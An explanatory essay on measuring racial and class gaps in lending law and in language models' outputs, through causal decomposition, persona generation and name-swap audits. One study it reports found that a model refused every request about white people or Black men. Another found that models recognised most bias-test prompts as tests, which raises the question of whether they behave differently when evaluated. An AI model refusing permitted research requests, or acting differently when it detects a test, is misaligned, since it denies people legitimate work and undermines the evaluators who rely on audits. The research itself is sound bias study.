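Under federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit of all kinds, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of race) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another). A lender can defend a rule with a disparate impact as a business necessity, but may still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm.

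The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give such enforcement a low priority and to begin removing disparate-impact liability from their rules. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to say that the act does not cover disparate impact. Under the proposal, deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race would still count as disparate treatment.

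The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. An executive order or a regulation cannot repeal that statute, and private plaintiffs can bring these claims whatever the agencies' priorities are. Some states also have their own laws against disparate impact in lending. A lender's legal exposure in late 2026 therefore depends on the type of loan, the state and the version of Regulation B in force when it made the lending decision.

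Whether an edge remains in a graph is a different question from either legal one. As the automated mortgage systems show, an edge does not establish disparate treatment. Disparate treatment can also occur without an edge. If a lender chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants, race and denial could be independent once postcode was fixed, but the lender would still have discriminated on purpose. Evidence of why the lender chose postcodes would come from documents and testimony.

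The mismatch is greater for disparate impact. Suppose a lender refuses all mortgages under $100,000, and Black applicants more often want to buy cheaper homes. Adjusting for loan amount could remove the whole gap in denials, so the graph would have no line between race and denial. But the dispute is about the effect of the minimum itself, so an auditor has to leave loan amount out of the adjustment to measure the harm. The auditor then has to find out whether the lender needs the minimum and whether a lower one would work nearly as well.

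## Language models describing people: gaps through income and education

In a lending audit, an applicant's income exists before any model processes it. A language model that writes a customer profile or describes a fictional patient often generates the income itself. The model's own association between race and income can then produce a racial gap in its output, regardless of actual incomes.

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024 wrote profiles that included a social class, with 50 profiles for each racial group. The prompt either stated the person's race or gave only a name that suggested it. These are the shares that GPT-4o-mini made lower-class:

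| Group | Race stated | Name only | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 44% | 24% |
| Black | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| Hispanic | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| Asian | 0% | 28% | 24% |

The last column follows from the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report. When race was stated, GPT-4o-mini produced a gap of 14 points between Black and white people, compared with a real gap of 21, and a gap of 38 points between Hispanic and white people, compared with a real gap of 19. Command R+ described 90% of white people as upper-class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 42% of its Black profiles as upper-class, but it refused every request about white people or Black men, so its results can't be used to compare Black and white people.

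The names signalled more than race. All four models described between 72% and 82% of the people with "white" names as Jewish, and Llama 3.1 described 24% of them as rabbis. The "name only" column therefore partly reflects GPT-4o-mini's associations with Jewish names.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

The standard fairness model is a ready-made causal graph for dividing up such gaps. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort all the variables into four places:

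- the group, X
- confounders, Z, which are related to the group but which the group does not affect, such as age
- mediators, W, which the group may affect, such as education and income
- the outcome, Y

Arrows run from the group and the confounders to the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome. A bidirected edge joins the group and the confounders. The analyst can leave open how education and income affect each other but must assume there are no other hidden common causes.

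We cannot tell from the raw gap alone which arrows in the graph matter. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the gap in the Berkeley admissions data could come from applicants' choice of department alone, or from a rule that ignores department and favours men.

To separate the parts, write 0 for white people and 1 for minority people, and define

M(a, b, c) = Σ E(Y | X = a, z, w) · P(w | X = b, z) · P(z | X = c)

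where the sum runs over all values of the confounders z and the mediators w. In words, take people with the ages of group c, give them the incomes that group b has at those ages, and then give them the outcomes that group a has at those ages and incomes. The three parts of the gap are

direct = M(1, 0, 0) − M(0, 0, 0)

indirect = M(1, 1, 0) − M(1, 0, 0)

spurious = M(1, 1, 1) − M(1, 1, 0)

The direct, indirect and spurious parts add up to the raw gap because the intermediate terms cancel. The direct part is the effect of race that bypasses the mediators, the indirect part is the effect that runs through them, and the spurious part comes from differences, such as age, that race did not cause.

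Take an invented survey of marijuana use. At every age, 20% of white people and 40% of minority people have low incomes. Young people make up 40% of the white group and 60% of the minority group, and being young adds 5 percentage points to the chance of monthly use. Among older people, the chances are:

| | Low income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 15% |
| Minority | 27% | 12% |

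The white group's overall rate is 18%. If its members kept their ages and incomes but used marijuana at the minority group's rates for those ages and incomes, the overall rate would be 17%, so the direct part is −1 point. If they also had the minority group's incomes, it would be 20%, so the indirect part is +3 points. If they had the minority group's ages as well, it would be 21%, so the spurious part is +1 point. The three parts add up to the raw gap of 3 points.

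The order of these steps matters. If we had switched the incomes before the rates of use, the direct and indirect parts would each have been +1. Race lowers use among people with higher incomes and raises it among people with low incomes, so the sign of the direct effect depends on whose incomes we hold fixed. The formula uses white people's incomes by convention.

Opposite effects can cancel in the direct part, just as they can in a partial correlation. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Averaged over all applicants, the direct effect is exactly zero. The women are somewhat younger than the men, so averaging over women alone gives a direct effect of about 3.5 points. The formula above also averages over one group, so an exact zero is less likely but still possible.

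### When the model writes the whole person

A lender's risk score adds only the link from an applicant's data to the score, but a language model that invents a whole person also supplies the links between race, age and income. *The Personality Trap* (2026) shows that these invented people can be far from a random draw. Given only answers to a personality test, models typically invented people who worked in highly educated fields such as finance, engineering or research, and 29% of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary.

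To find out which of a model's links changes a gap, Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, starts with a real survey and replaces its links with the model's in steps. For drug use, the steps are:

| Step | What the prompt fixes | What the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race, age, sex, education, income | Marijuana use |
| 2 | Race, age, sex | Education, income, marijuana use |
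| 3 | Only that the person is an adult in the US in 2023 | Everything |

At each step, the model writes a story of under 200 words for every row of the survey. The prompt lists the known facts and the possible values of the unknown ones, and the story has to mention them all. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads the story and picks a value for each unknown fact. The formula for M stays the same, but each of its three factors can now come from either the survey or the model. Splitting the gap again after each step shows which part each replacement changed.

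Plečko tested 10 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on samples of 8,192 people from each of three US surveys. Two of the surveys compared Black and Hispanic people, pooled as one minority group, with white people. The third compared women with men. In the real data the parts were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
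| Monthly marijuana use, by race | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes, by race | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Salary below $50,000, by sex | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The spurious parts for marijuana and diabetes have opposite signs because the minority group is younger, and young people use more marijuana but have less diabetes.

Using Llama to extract facts from the stories adds some error. When a person checked 140 facts against the drug-use stories, 4.9% were missing or unclear, and Llama's answers matched the person's on 96.4% of the rest. Llama had to output a value even when the story gave none, so its own associations could enter the data. The share of missing or unclear facts is small, but the effects being measured are also only a few points.

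### Marijuana use in Gemma's stories

The clearest case of a changed sign came from Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| What Gemma filled in | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real survey) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | about 3.7 |
| Also education and income | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 1.0 ± 4.9 | 5.8 ± 8.9 |

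In reality, minority people used marijuana less often than white people of the same age, sex, education and income. In stories where Gemma filled in education and income as well as drug use, minority characters used it more often than white characters, with a raw gap of about 10.6 points. Practically none of that gap ran through education and income, so it can't be explained by the model making minority characters poorer and therefore likelier to use drugs.

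Gemma showed a stereotype about minorities and marijuana only when it also generated people's education and income. When it was given real people's education and income, it produced no significant direct effect in either direction (second row of the table). This complicates Plečko's conclusion that Gemma encodes the stereotype.

Different incomes can change an effect that bypasses income, as the invented survey shows. Suppose that a model keeps the survey's table of marijuana use but makes 60% of white people low-income instead of 20%. The direct part goes from −1 to +3, because more of the comparison now falls on low-income people, among whom race raises use. Plečko explains Gemma's reversal similarly.

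Another possibility is that Gemma's rule for drug use changed with the prompt, since language models are sensitive to wording. The method assumes that the rule is the same whether Gemma receives a person's income as a fact or makes it up in the same story. An auditor could check this by giving the invented education levels and incomes back to the model as known facts. If the rates of drug use stayed the same, the explanation through incomes would be much more convincing.

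The last row is inconclusive because its interval runs from −9.3 to +7.3, which is very wide for a sample of 8,192 stories. The interval is probably this wide because Gemma, left to choose everything, wrote too few white and minority people who were otherwise alike. An audit's findings about Gemma therefore depend on how much of the person the prompt leaves open, and anyone who reports only one of these rows should specify which one.

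### Diabetes in Qwen's stories

The diabetes gap reversed in the other direction. Diabetes was 3.2 points more common in the minority group in the survey, but 9.7 points less common in the stories Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B wrote when it filled in everything. The direct part went from +5.7 to −1.8 ± 1.6 and the indirect part from +2.7 to −6.3 ± 1.5, while the spurious part shrank from −5.2 to −1.6 ± 3.3.

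The mediators here were education, income, body mass index and exercise. When Qwen was given all of these as facts and filled in only diabetes, the indirect part was 3.2 points, close to the real 2.7. So Qwen linked poverty and weight to diabetes about as strongly as they are linked in the survey. The indirect part fell to about zero (−0.1 ± 1.8) when Qwen also filled in the mediators, and became strongly negative when it filled in race, age and sex as well. Qwen's errors were mostly about who is poor, overweight or inactive.

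The direct part was already close to zero (0.2 ± 2.1) when Qwen filled in only diabetes status, so its answers lacked a racial difference that remains in the survey among people with the same recorded circumstances.

Training against stereotypes might have caused this pattern, though the experiment doesn't test that. A reversal that looks flattering to a group can still harm it. A health department that used such stories to plan diabetes care would underestimate how much care minority patients need.

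Across the ten models, between 7% and 44% of the estimated effects had the opposite sign from the real effects. Qwen 3.5 27B had the most reversals, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B tied for the fewest. Between 15% and 44% of effects had the right sign but were larger than in reality.

These percentages count every effect, however small or uncertain. Each model has 27 effects (three parts × three steps × three surveys), and for nine of them the real effect was indistinguishable from zero. The true signs of those nine are unknown, so a model could appear to reverse them by chance. Of Gemma's three reversals in the drug-use survey, only the +4.3 was statistically significant. The two cases described in detail are better evidence than the range of percentages.

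Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. The most similar pair was Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about the developer's other models, and even weaker evidence about that model's successors.

### What the split takes for granted

Plečko assumes the graph, whereas the causal discovery programs tried to learn theirs from data. Assuming the graph avoids the disagreements between programs but makes the results depend on where the analyst puts each variable. For example, Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode as an example of a confounder. If discrimination influenced where people live, postcode is a mediator, and reclassifying it turns part of the "spurious" gap into an indirect effect of race.

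Hidden common causes can still bias the real-world figures. If poor health lowers people's incomes and also makes diabetes more likely, holding income fixed creates a false link between race and diabetes, as with the hidden illness in the simulations. Some arrows may also point the wrong way, since diabetes can make it harder to work or exercise. If one group is less willing to admit drug use to a government survey, some of the −3.8 points reflects how people answer. The top income band in the drug-use survey covers everyone above $75,000, so income is held only roughly fixed.

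In step 1, the researcher writes every fact in the prompt, and the only other influence on the model's answer is the random choice of words. The stated income comes from the survey row, so no hidden variable can affect both it and the answer. The direct effect of −1.8 is therefore close to an experimental result, but any bias in the survey figure carries over to the change from −3.8 to −1.8.

Step 2 lacks that protection. While writing a story, the model may make the person a student or put them in a particular city. Such details can influence both income and drug use in the story, which makes them common causes that are missing from the data. An auditor could ask for these details and record them, or fix them in the prompt. Experiments that vary one attribute at a time avoid the problem because the researcher fixes income as well as race.

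Pooling Black and Hispanic people is a weakness on both sides because a model can describe them quite differently, as GPT-4o-mini did with social class. If a model treats the two groups in opposite ways, the pooled effect can be near zero even though each group's own effect is not.

### Taking the attributes away from the model

If the gaps come from details the model fills in, one solution is to supply more of those details. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, choose the person's attributes outside the model and ask it only to write the story. Their example is an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service.

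The system picks out the attributes that the request mentions or asks for. It estimates their joint distribution from survey data, and takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one. The user then decides which parts of the gap to remove. A program adjusts the survey data accordingly, draws a complete set of attributes from the adjusted data, and puts them into the prompt as fixed facts. The system then checks that the story contains them.

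The adjustment removes the effects of race by treating everyone as if they belonged to the reference group. A Black person at the 30th percentile of income among Black people of the same age and sex gets the income at the 30th percentile for white people of that age and sex. The program then adjusts the later attributes in the same way, working down the graph.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four models on the same three surveys and one simulated population. With all three parts removed, the average gap in the final outcomes was 0.54 percentage points, compared with 6.56 in the original populations. The direct, indirect and spurious parts averaged 0.40, 0.20 and 0.07 points, so the small total did not come from large effects cancelling out.

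The system can also keep the real gaps, which would suit someone who wants fictional applicants to resemble actual ones. Used this way, it reproduced the raw gaps in final outcomes to within 0.7 points on average. With an ordinary prompt, the four models missed those gaps by 4 to 10 points. The four included Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4, which are newer than the models in the earlier experiment. Adding the true percentages to the prompt made both Qwen models more accurate but raised Llama 3 8B's average error from 4.1 to 12.4 points.

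Users can keep the paths they consider legitimate, much as a lender can defend a variable as a business necessity. In the simulated population, the gap between women and men in the chance of a salary below $50,000 was 9.3 percentage points. Removing everything except the paths through education left a gap of 4.2 points. The user decides whether those paths are acceptable, and the software applies that decision.

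Requests can also reverse the direction, giving someone's age, education and salary and asking for their sex. With all effects removed, the system draws the sex from the real proportions of men and women at that age and ignores the salary, so a high salary no longer makes the character more likely to be a man.

The method needs data on the right population and a believable graph. Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could supply the graph from the variables' names alone, using 12 examples with five orderings of the names each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts, and Gemma 4 31B in 36. Astra's nine other graphs were reasonable alternatives. In an example about content moderation, it sometimes treated a message's content as a confounder, while the reference treated it as a mediator of the effect of the writer's language. We can't tell from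 the names which is right, but the part of the gap that runs through content counts as an effect of language only if content is a mediator.

The small remaining gaps are also less impressive than they may seem, because the attributes have no gap when they enter the prompt and the test mainly checks that the model repeats them. Depending on the model, it repeated about 99% or more of them. The model's own associations are unchanged and can still shape anything the prompt leaves open. One sample story is about Martha, a woman aged 60 to 74 with some college education, a part-time job and a salary below $25,000. The system fixed those five facts, and the model added that she works as a library assistant and gardens in her suburban backyard. Okanović and colleagues warn that stereotypes can remain in the text, and their measurements do not show whether a man with Martha's age, schooling and salary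 would also have become a library assistant.

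## Language models tested with race and income varied separately

An auditor who can write a model's inputs can find what causes a gap by experiment, without a graph. The auditor invents applicants, chooses each one's race and income by separate coin tosses, and asks the model to rate them. Unlike in records of real people, race and income are then uncorrelated except by chance, so a gap between the racial groups cannot come from a difference in stated income.

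### A two-by-two test

Suppose a model rates loan applications from 0 to 100 and gives these average ratings (the figures are invented):

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 80 |
| Black | 66 | 78 |

Being Black lowers the rating by 4 points at the lower income and 2 points at the higher one, an average of 3. The higher income raises the rating by an average of 11 points. With equal numbers of applications for each of the four combinations of race and income, white applicants average 75 and Black applicants 72, so the difference between these averages gives the 3-point effect of race without any adjustment.

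If the same model rated real applicants, of whom 70% of the white group and 40% of the Black group had higher incomes, the average ratings would be 77 and 70.8. To estimate the effect of race from this 6.2-point gap, an auditor would need accurate incomes, and there would have to be no hidden variable related to both race and the rating. The experiment meets both conditions because the income in the prompt is exactly the income the model receives, and race is assigned by a coin toss, which shares no causes with anything else in the application.

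Faithfulness matters much less too, because once the auditor sets the income, no effect through income can offset a direct effect of race. Opposite effects of race among poor and rich applicants can still cancel. The auditor could see this in the four averages, but detecting a difference between two race effects takes four times as many requests as detecting an average race effect of the same size. Requests are usually cheap enough for that.

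The auditor still has to decide whether to state income. If the prompt gives only race, the model may infer income from it, and the measured effect of race includes any effect of that inference. If the prompt gives both, the experiment measures the effect of race at a fixed income.

### Explanations tailored to students

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested whether language models write simpler science and mathematics explanations for some students than for others. Their American student profiles combined race, income, gender, disability, location, type of school and type of college. They sampled 100 of the 4,860 possible combinations and built another 100 profiles for India, with caste in place of race. No profile included information about the student's ability.

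The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B on two tasks. In one, the model had to choose which of five worked problems was the right difficulty for the student. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers measured the explanation's reading level in school grades.

Across the two countries, 34 comparisons by income were statistically significant, more than for any other attribute. All four models gave more complex material to students with higher incomes. The effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, and the largest was in Qwen's choice of difficulty for Indian students. For American students, GPT-4o-mini explained physics, chemistry and mathematics problems at a grade level of 11.23 for those with high incomes and 10.62 for those with low incomes, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

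Race mostly made no significant difference. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o's mathematics explanations were 0.31 standard deviations simpler for students in one of the study's two Hispanic categories than for white students. Qwen's explanations also differed, by 0.27 standard deviations, between students in that Hispanic category and Native American students.

These results don't establish that the models respond to class but ignore race. The study had six racial categories and three income levels, so if the sample was balanced, each racial group had about half as many profiles as each income level, making an effect of race harder to detect than an income effect of the same size. The sample of 100 profiles also covered only 2% of the possible combinations, so race could be slightly correlated with the other attributes by chance.

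The type of college may also have indicated race. Explanations for students at historically Black colleges were simpler than those for students at Ivy League universities by 0.28 standard deviations, close to the 0.24 for community colleges. The models may have reacted to the racial association, to prestige or to both.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that disadvantages compound, and report a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles. But separate effects that add up would also produce a large gap between these extremes. In the two-by-two example, the richer white applicants score 14 points above the poorer Black ones, which is the sum of the two average effects (3 and 11). The gap equals that sum in any two-by-two table, whether or not the attributes interact. The Indian profiles provide better evidence of interaction, because disability lowered the reading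 level by 0.54 grades in one caste category and 1.06 in another.

### Race and education in credit, hiring and housing

For a complete crossing of race with a marker of class, the best recent example is an experiment by Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*. It varied education and kept income constant. Every loan applicant, for instance, earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680. Race, gender, age, citizenship and education each took two values, which makes 32 profiles, and 18 models rated every profile ten times in each of three settings. The average effects, in points out of 100, were:

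| Change in the profile | Credit | Hiring | Rental housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| No degree to degree | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Man to woman | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |

All 18 models rated Black applicants higher in hiring and housing. In credit, 14 did so, while others, including Claude Sonnet 5, rated them lower.

White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings: 75.87, 92.71 and 86.62. Since every combination appeared equally often, the group's averages would be about 75.8, 92.9 and 86.7 if the effects of race, gender and education added up. The actual averages are within 0.2 points of these, so the models did not noticeably penalise this combination in particular. The group came last because being white, being male and having no degree each lowered the average slightly.

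### Labels tried one at a time

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) varied race and class, but never in the same description. They asked six models to act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 answers about students. Each description used either "a student" or one of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "African American female". Descriptions with a racial label didn't state the student's class, so the models could infer one.

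Class had the largest and most consistent effects. When the models were given only the label and planned what a student would do after graduation, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than the unlabelled student on a four-point scale and affluent students 0.39 points higher. In college counselling, the differences were −0.42 and +0.47.

The effects of race depended on the question. In college counselling, African American girls scored 0.37 points above the unlabelled student and Asian girls 0.36 above. Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below the unlabelled student in questions about extracurricular activities and 0.28 below in selection for gifted programmes. Part of each difference may come from having a label at all, because nearly every label raised the rating when a description was vague and negative.

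Labels affected the models' ratings most when the description contained little else. Class labels moved ratings by 0.31 points on average when the label was the only information, but by 0.08 when the description included average grades and attendance. For race, the figures were 0.15 and 0.06. This may be because models fill gaps in a description with what they associate with a group. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, as its ratings for labelled students stayed high even when the description included average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias overall, with a significant average difference for only one of the 14 labels.

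Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, found that four small models from 2024 favoured poorer applicants when deciding on college applications that did not mention race. Among the academically strongest applicants to highly selective colleges, Google's Gemma 2 admitted 27% of those from the lowest socioeconomic fifth, more than four times the rate for the highest fifth. The profiles kept the real-world correlation between income and test scores, so the researchers had to use regression to separate their effects. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an income effect found in one task will have the same direction in another.

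### Résumés that differ only in the name

Job applications seldom state race, so hiring audits usually signal it with a name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, with less uniform results.

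In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, covering four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. The eight models they tested generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, and women moderately higher than men. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

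By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which models gave systematically worse advice about people with names common among minorities and women, and the worst advice about Black women.

The direction of the racial gap may also have changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, two favoured them by margins that could be chance given the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues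 attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but the study tested only one earlier model.

An average gap can hide how often a name changes the answer, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of all pairs. The gap implies that it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these and the white name in about 1,460. Even the later model with the fewest such pairs had 547. Some of these differences may be due to the individual names rather than race. The auditor could check this by running pairs with two names from the same group.

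Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included comparisons of that kind. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models from 2026, varying only the name. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale. When the models ranked several candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as large an effect as any from race.

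Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of the answers, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. This doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference, because they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. Because such a comparison reveals nothing about preferences, the researchers also varied the quality of the applications, which reduced the share of answers identifying a fairness or bias test to 2%. They balanced quality across racial groups so that it could not bias the result.

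### What else a name signals

Even when names are assigned at random, a name can signal class as well as race, so the two can still be confounded. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to see a name as Black if it was one that less educated Black mothers often choose, such as DaShawn or Tanisha, than if it was one that highly educated Black mothers often choose, such as Jalen or Nia. Researchers who pick the most recognisably Black names therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background.

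The measured gap is then the effect of race plus the product of the effect of class and the difference in class that the names suggest. Suppose that the Black names in an audit suggest a class background half a standard deviation lower than the white names do, and that the model takes off 2 points for each standard deviation lower in class. The audit would find a gap of 1 point even if the model ignored race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from names, but that result may not hold for language models.

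Stating a candidate's education and income reduces how much the name signals about class, though the name can still hint at family background. Another option is to match the Black and white names on perceived class, but Gaddis's findings suggest that this would favour names that readers less often recognise as Black, so the audit would tend to understate the effect of race. A fuller design would use names of both higher and lower perceived class for each race and estimate the effects of race and class separately, as in the two-by-two table. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used five names for each combination of race and gender, acknowledge that they cannot separate race from class.

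An auditor can also signal race in several ways and see whether the results agree. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did this by sending three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two of the signals gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions.

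Names were a weak signal of race in that study. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black first names as Black between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, it did so 99% of the time. If a study finds no gap between names, it may therefore be only because the model did not infer race from them. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this and found that their models usually identified the intended race in over 90% of cases, perhaps because the study used full names.

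A gap can also appear when the model doesn't recognize the user's race. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet it had the largest gaps of the three models between that dialect and standard English. It was responding to features of the language, regardless of what it inferred about the speaker.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Some scholars object to changing race while holding everything else fixed. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a collection of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class, some of which can be changed separately. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a stronger claim in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which is mainly about sex but also concerns race. In a causal graph, arrows run from a social category to features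 such as a person's job or choice of college. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these features are part of what makes the category what it is. If so, changing the category while keeping all the features does not describe a coherent alternative person.

An auditor can reply that the experiment changes the text the model receives, not anyone's race. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" is a well-defined change with a measurable effect. Sen and Wasow would agree, since the designs they recommend include studies of how people respond to a racial signal. This reply seems sufficient for finding out what a model does.

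Varying race and income separately does not settle which signals count as race. For example, Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a historically Black college would reveal race. Gupta and colleagues treated historically Black colleges as a type of college, separate from race. If a model marks down graduates of these colleges, the first design removes the effect and the second counts it as an effect of college. Both measurements can be correct. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that no experiment will decide whether to call the effect racial, because that depends on what we think race is.

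### Equal approvals, different internals

A racial signal can also affect a model internally without changing its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, location and loan terms, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

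The model processes a prompt in 48 layers, each producing a long list of numbers for the next. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average list for white names from the average list for Black names at each layer. The size of the difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. The numbers themselves also get larger, so the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

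To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal state as it processed 32 approved applications with white names, pushing that state towards the one for Black names. In some of the middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing approved applications with Black names the opposite way had little effect, so the denials were not simply the result of disturbing the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, which also approved the two groups about equally often, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to change.

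Pushes in the later layers had little effect, even though the difference was largest there. But when Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the difference from layer 46 by 10 and added it at layer 24, that was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the model keeps information related to race and learns not to use it in its final steps.

These pushes were far stronger than anything a name produces by itself. Pushes based on differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which supports the racial interpretation, but they were also weaker because those differences were smaller. The experiment shows that the information can change a decision, but not that it did so in any of the 1,500 pairs.

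A conditional-independence graph of these applications would correctly show no line between race and approval. In the simulated model whose group averages developers had equalised, holding poverty fixed revealed the effect of race. That wouldn't work here, because the applications in each pair already match on everything except the name. The missing line rules out an effect of race on approval only for this kind of prompt. With other instructions or another kind of application, the later layers might not suppress the signal. Testing that would require a new experiment or examining the model's internals.

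### What happens with real applicants

Randomisation gives Black and white applicants the same distribution of incomes, but among real applicants the distributions differ. A model could ignore race, pass every test that changes only the name, and still rate real Black applicants lower on average because it gives higher ratings to people with higher incomes. The 11-point income effect would produce a gap of 3.3 points among the real applicants in the two-by-two example.

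Removing names does not solve this. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between racial groups hardly changed, and the models could still infer race accurately from what was left. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports similar inferences from résumés written for Australian jobs.

Evidence from real applicants is scarce because employers and vendors hold the data. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool. The study found that such tools increase racial bias and repeatedly reject the same people. An experiment on invented résumés could not have measured either effect, because both depend on who applies and where.

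An auditor can combine the model's average rating for each race and income, taken from the experiment, with the number of real applicants in each group, taken from the records. For the model in the two-by-two table, the gap among real applicants was 6.2 points. If Black applicants had the same incomes as white applicants, 2.6 points would remain. A test that changed only the name would miss the other 3.6 points, which come from the difference in incomes.
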